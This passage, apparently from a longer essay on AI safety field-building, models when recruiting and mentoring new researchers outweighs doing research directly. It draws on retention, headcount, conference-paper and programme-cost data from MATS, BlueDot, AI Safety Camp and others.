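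People seem to take longer to become full mentors, though some have managed it in less than the three years assumed in the base case. Nanda was training newcomers for MATS in the winter of 2022–23, between two and three years after he left university, and a year later his training phase had nearly 40 participants. Within months of Hobbhahn's fellowship, MATS listed Apollo among the alumni-founded organisations that were taking on new people, and he has since become a MATS mentor. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, joined a weekly discussion group as a first-year student at Harvard and later directed the university's AI safety group, so he was helping to recruit others before he had a full-time job in the field.

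Bergal chose Nanda, Hobbhahn and Wu for her essay because she thinks they do high-impact work, so they are poor examples of the typical recruit. Many researchers never mentor anyone. MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, so Hobbhahn's route is uncommon even among people who got through a selective programme. If only a fifth of recruits ever become mentors, only a fifth of the recruiting rate contributes to compounding, however soon those recruits start mentoring.

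People who are able to mentor may also not be willing to. In summer 2023 MATS approached seven people it had picked as possible mentors in governance and strategy, and only one was interested. Before its 2024 programmes it wrote to 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security, asked them to spread the word, and heard from seven more who might take part. MATS said the supply of governance mentors would limit any larger move into that area. One explanation it offered was that other fellowships were already making good use of the available people. That would be good for the field, but it would also mean that training newcomers faster wouldn't end the shortage.

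Programmes can deliberately shorten the generation time. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for founding organisations and field-building to its ten-week fellowship. People can run a good course or student group without first becoming good researchers, so G could fall well below three years for this kind of work. The track's first participants may help to settle whether such people attract strong researchers as reliably as experienced mentors do.

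### How many stay

MATS reported, after training 446 fellows over four years, that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Clay found the same figure for his nine fellowships. If the average alum finished two years ago, 80% retention implies attrition of 0.11 a year, which is close to the base case. The rate is 0.22 if the average alum finished one year ago and 0.07 if it was three. Programmes that have expanded recently have many recent alumni, so the higher rates deserve some weight.

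This calculation assumes that everyone outside the field once worked in it and then left, but some of them will never have found a safety job. The recruiting rate, b, already excludes people who never become researchers, so anyone who estimates it from researchers and then takes attrition from the 80% figure will subtract those people twice. The timing of departures also matters. A group that loses a fifth of its members in the first month and nobody afterwards needs a very different model from one that loses a tenth every year, yet both would report retention of about 80% after two years. Clay says his data could show retention one, two and three years after a fellowship, but he hasn't yet calculated it.

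The agreement between the two estimates is limited evidence that either is accurate. Their samples overlap, because a third of Clay's profiles are of people who did MATS. Clay also included current participants, who haven't had a chance to leave. He found people only if they mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have returned to unrelated careers have less reason to mention it. He judged by eye, partly with AI tools, whether a job counted as AI safety, and told a commenter that he had used no formal definition. He fairly calls the result directional.

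Surveys have a similar problem, because satisfied alumni are more likely to answer. An analysis of the 2025 alumni survey by MATS describes the 123 respondents as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. The follow-up to the spring 2024 extension reached 18 of 36 scholars, of whom 11 were working full-time on AI safety. The share among all 36 could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the other 18 were, to 81%, if all of them were, though neither extreme is likely.

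Published lists of alumni are weaker still as evidence. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 people who work on reducing risks from frontier AI, out of more than 200 fellows. ERA presents them as a selection, so the list shows neither that only 13% of fellows stayed nor that most did. Entries can also go out of date. The list places one former fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but a profile on the same page says she now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

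People who leave the field can still contribute to it. MATS counts alumni who return to academia or industry as successes if they do more safety-relevant work there, or gain skills that later get them hired in the field. A constant attrition rate overstates the loss by treating all of them as gone for good. But it may understate the loss in another way, because some people contribute far more than others. In its review of the summer 2023 programme, MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five scholars accounted for most of the impact. If so, the loss depends heavily on whether those few stay, and we can infer very little about that from an 80% average.

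This uncertainty matters more when recruiting is slow. At b = 0.5, a programme can badly misjudge retention and still estimate its break-even horizon to within a few months. At b = 0.25, the horizon is 6.1 years if a is 0.1 and 9 years if a is 0.2, so a programme that recruits slowly needs to know where its alumni went to judge whether it is worthwhile.

Helping existing researchers stay also builds the field, and it avoids the training delay. With three years left and the base-case attrition rate, a trained researcher who decides not to leave contributes about 2.6 researcher-years on average, while a new recruit contributes 1.8. Finding someone a grant or introducing her to an employer may also take much less time than finding a new person. MATS considered the three unemployed scholars in its follow-up a partial failure of its support at the end of the programme. It proposed identifying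 people at risk earlier and giving more career coaching so that they would have backup plans. On a short timeline, this kind of help could easily be worth more than a larger intake, though it too counts only if the person would otherwise have left.

### Recruits who go into capabilities work

A recruit who leaves AI safety to teach mathematics stops doing safety research but does no harm. If she leaves for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, she may bring transformative AI closer, so it's reasonable to give her years there a negative value.

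Let p be the share of recruits who end up in capabilities work, and let k be the number of researcher-years of safety work that one year of theirs cancels out. The field loses the researcher it was hoping for and suffers the harm as well, so the effective recruiting rate is

b(1 − p(1 + k)).

The table shows the results of the break-even formula at this rate, with the other values from the base case. For simplicity, recruits who go into capabilities work are assumed to start after the same delay, and leave at the same rate, as those who go into safety work.

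| Share who go into capabilities work (p) | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 years | 3.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 10% | 3.5 years | 3.9 years | never |

If a year of capabilities work does about as much harm as a year of safety work does good, a few recruits leaving for capabilities work hardly changes whether recruiting is worthwhile. If the harm is ten times the good, recruiting stops being worthwhile on any timeline once slightly more than 7% of recruits leave for capabilities work, and above about 9% it does more harm than good.

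The available figures for p are close to that limit. MATS reports that 3.7% of surveyed alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, and that one person who had joined a capabilities team moved to safety projects as soon as possible. Clay estimates that 4.5% of the people in his data, or around 30, work at frontier AI companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. In the small follow-up to the spring 2024 extension, one scholar in 18 had taken a technical job unrelated to safety at a frontier company. All three figures share the weaknesses of the retention data. People who do capabilities work might well be reluctant to tell a safety programme, and some of the people Clay counted may do nothing that speeds up AI.

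The dispute is therefore mostly about k. In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional median scholar focused on safety is worth 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers, which puts k between 0.1 and 0.2. It argued that most capabilities researchers do work of little consequence, such as image generation, and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. The estimate is a judgement by an organisation with a stake in the answer, and it applies to the median researcher. Graduates of selective programmes whom frontier companies hire to work on their main models are unlikely to be median capabilities researchers, so k could be much higher for them.

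MATS also argues that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since mentors generally choose people who already do. It keeps its stipends well below what the median scholar could earn in an industry internship, and its application requires serious engagement with questions about AI safety, both of which should put off people who merely want a job in AI. A scholar who would have done capabilities work without the programme shouldn't count towards p. But MATS accepts that any extra skill she brings to that work from the training should count against the programme.

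The same retrospective prompted a long argument about whether safety-minded people do good inside AI companies. MATS would prefer the companies to have larger safety teams, with more experienced researchers who are more committed to reducing risk. It also thinks that if some alumni end up in pure capabilities work, it is better that they care about safety. It took seriously the worry that young researchers at these companies might drift from their original values or find it hard to raise the alarm, and said it was planning a workshop on safety culture.

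As evidence of commitment, MATS cited ratings by its mentors, who gave 85% of that winter's scholars at least 6 out of 10. A 5 meant that the scholar was partly motivated by reducing risk but might switch focus entirely if it became too inconvenient. A critic objected that many of the mentors were the wrong people to judge, because they had chosen to work at these companies or closely with them. MATS replied that mentors at the companies had been harsher, giving 78% of their scholars a 6 or more, compared with 90% for the average mentor elsewhere. It said that these mentors were more discerning or had more scholars with weak commitment, and probably both. The critic thought the second explanation much more likely. If that is right, the figures support the original worry, since the less committed scholars would be the ones working with mentors at the companies.

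The critic also argued that researchers at a frontier company are badly placed to judge whether working there is harmful, because their jobs depend on believing that it isn't. That is a reason to give their testimony less weight, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The case for having safety-minded people inside these companies also has a gap, because it needs examples of them changing what a company did, and good intentions aren't evidence of that.

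The break-even horizon depends heavily on how one classifies safety teams at AI companies. Clay leaves them out of his 4.5%, and MATS counts them as a success. Before the winter 2023–24 career fair, 23 scholars named the organisations they most wanted to meet, and the top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. If a third of a programme's recruits join safety teams at companies like these, the horizon stays at the base case of 3.2 years for someone who values their work in full. It rises to 4.6 years for someone who thinks their work achieves nothing. For someone who thinks it does as much harm as other safety work does good, the effective recruiting rate falls to 0.17 and the horizon rises to about 10 years.

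## How many researchers a year of recruiting adds

The break-even horizon depends more on the recruiting rate, b, than on anything else in the model. Halving b from its base-case value nearly doubles the horizon, from 3.2 years to 6.1. Nobody has measured b directly. One way to estimate it is to ask how much of the whole field's growth recruiters caused. Another is to compare the number of researchers a single programme added with the time its staff and mentors spent. The hard part of both methods is working out who would have joined anyway.

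### Counting the field

The headcounts 80,000 Hours uses for recent years come from Stephen McAleese, who counted the field in 2022 and 2025. For the second count, he listed every AI safety organisation he could find using web searches and an AI research tool. He looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and made an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalents. One version of his list has 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 full-time equivalents. It also has 49 organisations with 500 full-time equivalents in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he rounds these to 600 and 500, or 1,100 in total.

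McAleese fitted curves to data from 2010 to 2025 that rise by 21% a year for technical staff and 24% for technical organisations. For non-technical work, he gives about 30% a year for both staff and organisations. He also says a straight line fits the non-technical data well. A straight line has no constant growth rate, so the 30% is at best an average.

McAleese had no past headcounts, so he calculated these rates as if every organisation had always been its present size. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers therefore appear in the data from 2010 onwards. Because the method misses hiring by existing organisations, it overstates the early field's size and understates its growth rate. Someone who was around in 2015 objected that at most 30 people then worked on catastrophic risks from AI, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. In 2022 he had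 instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding, and got 28% a year for technical researchers.

Comparing the two counts avoids the problem. McAleese estimated that the field had 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022. By 2025 his count was 600 technical workers and 1,100 in total, which implies growth of 26% a year for technical workers and 40% a year overall. Some of that growth appears only because he found more organisations the second time. The 40% is the weaker figure because it implies that the number of non-technical workers grew by 71% a year, and the two counts covered different kinds of work. The 2022 count was mostly of researchers, whereas the 2025 list includes campaigners and 50 people at the European AI Office. One critic of the earlier list also thought that the true non-technical figure was nearer 55. Still, the growth was real, as the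 number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" rose from 45 to more than 300 over the same three years.

Readers of the 2025 count found errors in both directions. It listed Apart Research twice. It gave Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 people, though someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. It gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 10 people, though a staff member put the number at about 18. It also missed many Chinese groups. The Berkeley staff member argued that the count measures employment at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed. Another reader noticed that his estimates for past years keep rising and suggested that the current figure might be too low by 50–100%. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed his method, which explains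 much of the revision but doesn't rule out an undercount.

A continuous growth rate of 0.2, or about 22% a year, is a reasonable round figure for the technical field. The longer series from 80,000 Hours implies 54% a year, but it combines someone else's 2017 estimate with McAleese's 2025 estimate, so some of that growth may come from the change of method.

### Counting papers

Counting papers gives a very different result. A small team with a grant from BlueDot used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers.

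| Conference year | Safety papers | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 7 |
| 2021 | 31 | 7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 10 |
| 2023 | 101 | 15 |
| 2024 | 370 | 42 |
| 2025 | 744 | 61 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 83 |

Between 2019 and 2025 the number of safety papers roughly doubled every year, growing several times faster than McAleese's headcount. The conferences grew by about 29% a year, from 2,701 accepted papers to 12,249, which explains only a small part of the increase. Most of the rest probably comes from machine-learning researchers who took up safety topics without joining a safety organisation. Many of the papers are on subjects that AI companies have commercial reasons to care about, such as alignment training (457 papers) and attacking a model to find its faults, known as red-teaming (286). Only 9 are on control, the study of how to use an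 AI system safely even if it is working against its users. The team warns that some papers may have little to do with catastrophic risk, and that the conferences miss much of the safety research that appears as preprints, reports and blog posts.

The team also searched the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 it could retrieve from 2026. The search misses perhaps a tenth of affiliations, and it can't detect an author who took an online course and never mentioned it. Even so, the organisations that do most of the recruiting seem to have played no direct part in most of the recent growth in papers.

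Headcounts for 2026 are less precise. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the AI companies' safety-focused staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. That could mean a few hundred people, compared with about 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in one version of McAleese's list.

The number of people in training is clearer, and it is large relative to the field. If the field of 1,100 grew by 40% in a year and also replaced the tenth who left, it would need about 550 new people. Programmes expect to train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, nearly four for each new person needed. Some fellows do more than one programme, but many of these fellowships still can't be adding a full-time researcher to the field.

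### Why growth is not the recruiting rate

Suppose that a share s of the field recruits full-time. Each recruiter adds b people a year, and people leave at rate a. Others would have come anyway, because of a news story, a new model or a job advertisement. Call this inflow i, as a share of the field per year. Then

growth = b·s − a + i.

With annual growth of 0.2 and attrition of 0.1, recruiting and the inflow that would have come anyway (i) must together add 0.3 a year. If a fifth of the field recruits and i is 0, the number of researchers a year of recruiting adds (b) is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. If i is 0.2, recruiting accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.3, and b falls to 0.5. The same observed growth is therefore consistent with a break-even horizon of 1.7 years or 3.2 years.

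| Inflow that would have come anyway (i) | b if a tenth of the field recruits | b if a fifth recruits | b if three tenths recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The share of people who recruit is uncertain too. In one version of McAleese's technical list, MATS, Constellation and LISA (a London workspace that also hosts training) account for 48 of 620 full-time equivalents, or about 8%. But neither of his lists includes BlueDot, 80,000 Hours or Kairos, and mentors also spend part of their time recruiting, so the true share could easily be twice as high.

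Only 16% of 2026 safety papers have a detected link, which suggests that i is large. If recruiters caused the same share of new arrivals, b would be about 0.24 with a fifth of the field recruiting and 0.47 with a tenth. These estimates are probably too low for the people McAleese counts, because somebody who takes a job at a small safety charity is more likely to have come through a course or fellowship than a professor who adds red-teaming to an existing research programme. A training delay also raises the estimates, because researchers who start work today were recruited when there were fewer recruiters. With growth of 0.2 and a delay of one year, b is about a fifth higher than the table shows.

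Even a perfect version of this calculation would give an average over everyone who recruits. Someone deciding what to do next year needs to know how many people one more recruiter would add. That number could be much lower than the average if existing programmes already reach most of the people who are easy to persuade.

### What programmes produce

Programmes offer a more direct estimate, since we can count both the people who come out and the time that went in. On the earlier estimate, BlueDot has added nearly 100 careers since it began in 2021. If its present team of seven had worked there for five years, or 35 staff-years, b would be about 2.9. The team was probably smaller at first, which would make b higher. But 80,000 Hours points out that its estimate leaves out the work of course facilitators, as well as alumni who will later leave or join the field. If the courses made alumni 2%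 more likely to join, instead of the 10% the estimate assumes, b would be about 0.6.

The estimate also starts from nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time AI safety jobs, which is close to McAleese's total for the entire field. Either almost everyone in AI safety has taken a BlueDot course, or BlueDot defines an AI safety job more broadly than McAleese does.

Fellowships take more time per person than courses. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. If mentors spend two hours a week on each fellow, and three quarters of fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months, a cohort takes roughly five years of mentors' time. McAleese put the MATS staff at 20 full-time equivalents in 2025. Half a year of their work per cohort is 10 staff-years, or 20 if the team has since doubled. Together, mentors and staff therefore spend 15 to 25 years of skilled work on each cohort. About 80%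 of alumni work in safety or security, which would be 96 people per cohort. If a tenth of those would not otherwise have joined, b is between 0.4 and 0.6.

AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which newcomers do research in teams, is leaner still. According to *My guess for the most cost effective AI safety projects*, its ninth edition had 133 participants and two organisers. For *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin), researchers from the consultancy Arb surveyed and tracked participants and concluded that 5–10% plausibly became researchers who otherwise would not have joined the field. They put the cost at $12,000–30,000 per researcher, compared with about $53,000 for a year's grant to learn the necessary skills. The assessment discloses that the camp's organisers commissioned it and that Arb's two directors are alumni of the camp.

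| Programme | Time counted | Assumed number of extra researchers | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | 35 staff-years | 10% of 1,000 | 2.9 |
| BlueDot | 35 staff-years | 2% of 1,000 | 0.6 |
| MATS, one cohort | 15–25 staff and mentor years | 10% of 96 | 0.4–0.6 |
| MATS, one cohort | 15–25 staff and mentor years | 30% of 96 | 1.2–1.9 |
| AI Safety Camp, ninth edition | 2 organiser-years at most | 5–10% of 133 | 3.3–6.7 |

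These figures are rough calculations from the sources above, and the programmes are not directly comparable. The camp's row leaves out the time of anyone who guided the projects. It also assumes that a very large edition converts participants at the same rate as the editions Arb studied. All these programmes have survived, but a new university group may achieve nothing, and 80,000 Hours says such groups can easily fall apart without strong organisers.

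The table also leaves out money. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. For 120 fellows, the stipends and computing alone cost $3.2 million. If that money could instead have funded researchers at $150,000 a year, it would have paid for about 22 researcher-years, and b for MATS would fall from 0.4–0.6 to between 0.2 and 0.3. Some of the money does pay for research, though, because fellows write papers while they train. The cost also matters less if money is about to become plentiful. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects large donations from Anthropic shareholders, after which good people and projects to fund would be scarce instead of money.

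### Who would have joined anyway

The most important number in the table is therefore the share of people who would not otherwise have joined, and for most programmes it is a guess. For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the field examined 17 programmes. None had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one published a full cost per outcome. None had said before a cohort began which outcomes it would measure.

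MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they would have done instead of the program, and let them choose several answers. It reports that 24% might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% might have done it with one, 21% might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% might have taken classes. Between 24% and 37% therefore might have done alignment research that winter anyway. MATS can't be credited with adding every scholar to the field, but these answers provide little evidence about who would have been in it three years later.

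A programme can also help by bringing people in sooner. If someone who would have joined anyway starts a year earlier, the field gains one researcher-year, provided that she would otherwise have started before transformative AI arrives. Someone who would not otherwise have joined adds T − L researcher-years, where T is the number of years left and L is the number of years spent training. With three years left and a year of training, that is two researcher-years, so speeding up two people by a year adds as much as recruiting one new person. With twenty years left, it takes nineteen people. On a short timeline, a programme that mostly speeds people up may therefore be nearly as valuable as one that changes their careers, and it matters less who would have joined anyway.

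Programmes seem to speed some people up. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10% of respondents said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker in AI governance, thinks her friends at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously perhaps six months earlier. But she adds that this led to a summer fellowship, so a small head start may have had larger effects later.

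It is also easy to count the same recruit several times. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood, says that the student group at Harvard was probably necessary for him to consider the career seriously. He also thinks that he owes his job to a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub at a retreat, and that he needed an internship at Redwood, through MATS or otherwise, to get it. If he is right, the people who ran the group, the retreat and the internship could each truthfully say that he would not be at Redwood without them. Adding up their claims would count him three times. An accurate estimate of b for Kaufman would divide one researcher by the total time that all of them spent on him.

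A comparison group would help more than further surveys. In summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time instead of leaving this to each research stream. Central scoring should make it easier to follow applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed out. Those who narrowly missed out may still find another fellowship, in which case the comparison would show how much MATS adds to a field that already has many programmes.

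### Better and worse recruits

A recruit half as productive as the recruiter effectively halves b, while one twice as productive doubles it and lowers the base-case horizon from 3.2 years to 2.1. A programme can therefore make up for recruiting few people by finding exceptional ones, and a large intake is no use if few of the recruits can do the work.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, tried to account for quality in a set of models it commissioned in 2023. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. Each is a year of work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resistant to attempts to fool them). The models weight a professor ten times as heavily as a scientist, and an engineer or PhD student a tenth as heavily. They also adjust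 for the person's ability, the relevance of their topic and the chance that they leave AI research, and they discount work by 20% for each year of delay.

The models' introductory example shows how heavily such estimates depend on long careers. A programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist. They graduate in two years and could work until year 60, so each adds an expected 0.02 × 58, or 1.16, research years before discounting. The programme produces 11.6 research years in total, or 58 per million dollars. If transformative AI arrives in ten years, each student could work for only eight years, and the total falls to 8 research years per million dollars.

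| Programme | Cost | Quality-adjusted research years | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One year of a highly able scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Five years of a highly able PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

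The last two rows, included for comparison, are for paying people modeled as ten times as able as average to work on a topic that the center considered ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Even so, the stipends came out ahead of the scientist, and the student group was not far behind. Discounting and lower productivity early and late in careers reduced the estimate for Atlas most, about seventyfold, because its participants were youngest. The estimate for the student group fell least, about twentyfold, because the group included PhD students who would soon be doing research. At very high discount rates, the student group came first.

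These results are now mainly of historical interest. The center had already replaced the summer course when it published them, and most of the inputs were quick guesses. The modellers had not discussed the Atlas figures with that programme's main organisers. Because the models measure cost in dollars, they can't be used to estimate b. But the results suggest that the age of recruits can matter more than their number.

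### The multiplier argument and its critics

Most of the evidence for the multiplier argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* concerns how easily recruiters can win people over. Bergal offers intuitions about how much the recruiter's own direct work would have been worth, but admits she has no rigorous way to compare it with recruiting. In 2021 she split her time between grants for technical safety and field-building, and came to think the field-building team was several times as impactful, perhaps ten. She says the technical opportunities look significantly better now, though she still thinks people underrate field-building.

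Cotton-Barratt's model makes the argument more precise. Suppose a movement of 10,000 people is gaining 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. An effort that brings in 10 extra people moves the whole growth curve forward by a day. The total gain is a day's work from each of the 90,000 people who have yet to join, or nearly 250 years. Each extra person therefore adds about 25 years of work. This figure is sensitive to the movement's final size, falling to 2.5 years if the limit is 20,000 people and rising to 2,500 years if it is ten million.

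A deadline removes much of this benefit. If growth continues at 10 people a day and transformative AI arrives in five years, moving the curve forward by a tenth of a day adds five years of work. The extra person would do that much herself, so she adds nothing through other people. The calculation also assumes that the movement's growth comes from its own members. Cotton-Barratt warns that the long-term effect could be much smaller if people join because of a new technology or political events, as seems to have happened in AI safety since language models became popular.

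In the discussion of Bergal's essay, one critic asked whether she had considered what recruits would otherwise do, and why somebody with a decade's experience in feeding the homeless or in public health should switch to AI safety. The critic had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressed to switch whatever their skills. The model does omit what recruits would otherwise do, since it counts only researcher-years in AI safety. If a recruit's old job did a fifth as much good as her new one, the effective recruiting rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the break-even horizon rises to about 3.9 years.

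One reply was that AI safety also needs people in operations, management and communications. Another commenter knew two doctors with strong public-health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk, and thought many people should change careers because the situation is an emergency. These two examples don't show how the average recruit's old and new jobs compare. Kairos has tried to address the problem more modestly, by wording its application decisions so that people better suited to other work consider that work, without discouraging promising people who take a rejection too seriously.

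Recruiting also takes time from the recruiter's own research. If her research is worth twice that of a typical recruit, she needs 6.1 years to break even, compared with 3.2 for an average researcher. Bergal thinks the people best suited to field-building have some combination of entrepreneurial, social, operational and communication skills. 80,000 Hours quotes a broader test from Jake McKinnon, a former leader of Stanford's effective altruism group: "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding." A brilliant researcher who dislikes organising could fail either test, so estimates of b from successful programmes don't apply to her.

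Career risk may put off some people who would be good at field-building. A commenter suggested that Bergal's team could insure them by promising $2,000–5,000 a month for up to five years if their project failed and they couldn't find another decent job. The commenter expected that few people would claim the money for long. But 80,000 Hours says people generally find it easier to move from direct work into field-building than to move back, which makes it harder to recruit first and switch to research near the end.

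So far, a shortage of new recruiters seems more common than the opposite problem, in which recruiters produce only more recruiters and nobody does the direct work. Kairos runs the Pathfinder Fellowship to help students build AI safety groups, but most participants have gone on to research roles despite having experience that would suit field-building. This adds researchers in the near term but slows compounding.

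The harshest critic in the discussion argued that earlier efforts to recruit people worried about AI risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies count as results of field-building, it has probably done far more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who counts them must also credit field-building with the wider movement against catastrophic risks. She thinks that without it the world would have gained little time and faced the same dangers with less understanding. She also expects new programmes to speed up AI much less than early ones may have done, because so many other people and so much money have since moved into AI. This last point seems the strongest, and it is the one that matters for someone choosing a job now. A commenter who partly agreed with her added that some field-building is predictably very good and some very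 bad, depending largely on whether it puts people in positions with incentives to build more powerful AI or to help others understand the situation.

### Doing both at once

A mentor who supervises newcomers on her own project gets some research done, and good research attracts people to the field. The model so far leaves out both effects.

Let θ be the research that a year of mentoring produces, as a share of a normal research year, and let b0 be the number of extra researchers that a year of direct work brings in by itself. Without attrition, a year of mentoring yields θ + b(T − L) researcher-years, and a year of direct work yields 1 + b0(T − L). They are equal when

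T = L + (1 − θ)/(b − b0).

If a year of mentoring still produces half the usual research, and ten years of direct work attract one person, the break-even horizon is 1 + 0.5/0.4 = 2.25 years instead of 3. The table uses the base-case values of b and L.

| Research done while mentoring (θ) | b0 = 0 | b0 = 0.1 | b0 = 0.25 | b0 = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 years | 3.5 years | 5.0 years | 11.0 years |
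| 0.5 | 2.0 years | 2.25 years | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 0.75 | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 2.0 years | 3.5 years |

Research that attracts as many people as recruiting does is always the better choice, since it also makes direct progress. Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that some direct work came close to this. He thought direct work was usually an inefficient way to grow a movement, but that a movement with too little of it would struggle to explain its purpose or show that its members were serious. People concerned about existential risk lacked the proven methods that poverty charities already had, and Cotton-Barratt believed that a lack of credible direct work was holding back interest in the problem. He therefore recommended research that clearly demonstrated a way to help, even over research with a larger immediate effect.

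That advice was probably better in 2015 than it is now. A field with nine safety papers a year at the main conferences needs examples much more than a field with a thousand, so b0 for an ordinary paper has probably fallen, though it may still be high for unusual work. 80,000 Hours gives the example of SB-1047, a proposed California AI safety law that set off a wide public debate and was probably many policymakers' first encounter with the subject.

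Mentoring within an existing programme may be the most efficient kind of recruiting, because the staff are already there. A mentor who spends two hours a week on a fellow for 12 weeks, and then for another six months, gives about 76 hours, or 4% of a working year. If that fellow has an 8% chance of becoming a researcher who would not otherwise have joined, the mentor's own b is about 2, and she breaks even after roughly a year and a half. This estimate applies only if an extra mentor lets the programme take an extra fellow, and it ignores the value of any research they do together.

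How much research a mentor finishes while supervising depends on how useful the fellow is. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the commenter who worried that newcomers would never catch up with AI systems also expected mentors and collaborators to gain less from working with them. If so, θ falls along with b. A mentor who now finishes three quarters of her normal research while supervising, and whose direct work attracts a tenth of a researcher a year, breaks even after 1.6 years. If the newcomers stop contributing and she has to fit her research around them, finishing only a quarter of it, she breaks even after about 2.9 years, even if she still recruits as many people.

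## Diminishing returns as the field grows

The break-even formula gives every researcher-year the same value, whether the field has fifty people or five thousand. In practice, an additional researcher-year is probably worth less as the field grows. Two teams that haven't heard of each other may run the same experiment. People also tend to take the most promising projects first, so newcomers choose from what is left. Some steps have to wait for others to finish. A large training run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*), and hiring ten more researchers won't make it finish sooner. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) found that scientists' output rises less than in proportion to the number of their co-authors, probably because large groups are hard to manage.

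The returns exponent, η, measures how output grows with the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers raises output by 62% when η is 0.7 and by 23% when it is 0.3.

### Crowding in the break-even formula

Diminishing returns favour research over recruiting only to the extent that the field grows before the recruit does her work. If η is 0.5, one more researcher adds only half as much as the average researcher produces, but this applies equally to the recruiter's own project and her recruit's.

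If output is proportional to N^η, an extra researcher adds an amount proportional to N^(η − 1). If the field grows at a continuous rate g without the recruiter's help, the value of an extra researcher falls at a rate of (1 − η)g. With g = 0.2 and η = 0.7, a year of work five years from now is worth 74% as much as a year of work now.

This acts like extra attrition. A group of recruits loses value at a rate of k = a + (1 − η)g, where before it was only a. But crowding also reduces the value of recruits' work while they are still training, so the break-even horizon solves

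e^(−(1 − η)gL)·(1 − e^(−k(T − L)))/k = 1/b.

The left side is what an average recruit contributes, in researcher-years at today's value, and the right side is the time it takes to find her. A growth rate of 0.2 roughly fits McAleese's counts of technical researchers. With the other base-case values, the horizon is 3.2 years if η is 1, 3.6 years if η is 0.7, and 4.35 years if η is 0.3.

| Growth the recruiter doesn't cause (g) | η = 1 | η = 0.7 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.3 |
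|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 years | 3.2 years | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.2 (22% a year) | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.35 years |
| 0.4 (49% a year) | 3.2 years | 4.1 years | 5.4 years | never |
| 0.69 (doubling every year) | 3.2 years | 5.6 years | never | never |

The faster the field grows by itself, the weaker the case for growing it further, although people often cite its fast growth as a sign that field-building works. A researcher who recruits gives up work she could do now, while researchers are scarce, for work her recruits will do later, when there are plenty of researchers and each one adds less. If she expects public alarm about AI to bring many newcomers into the field, she has a good reason to do her own research instead.

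The right growth rate, g, depends on whose work competes with the recruit's. Safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences have roughly doubled every year, mostly without the help of safety organisations. So g may be well above 0.2 for a programme that trains people in red-teaming, a subject with hundreds of papers, and lower for one in a subject that few outsiders have taken up.

Diminishing returns, like attrition, affect slow recruiters most. At b = 0.25 and g = 0.2, the break-even horizon rises from 6.1 years to 8.1 if η is 0.7, and recruiting never breaks even if η is 0.3.

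### Evidence on the returns exponent

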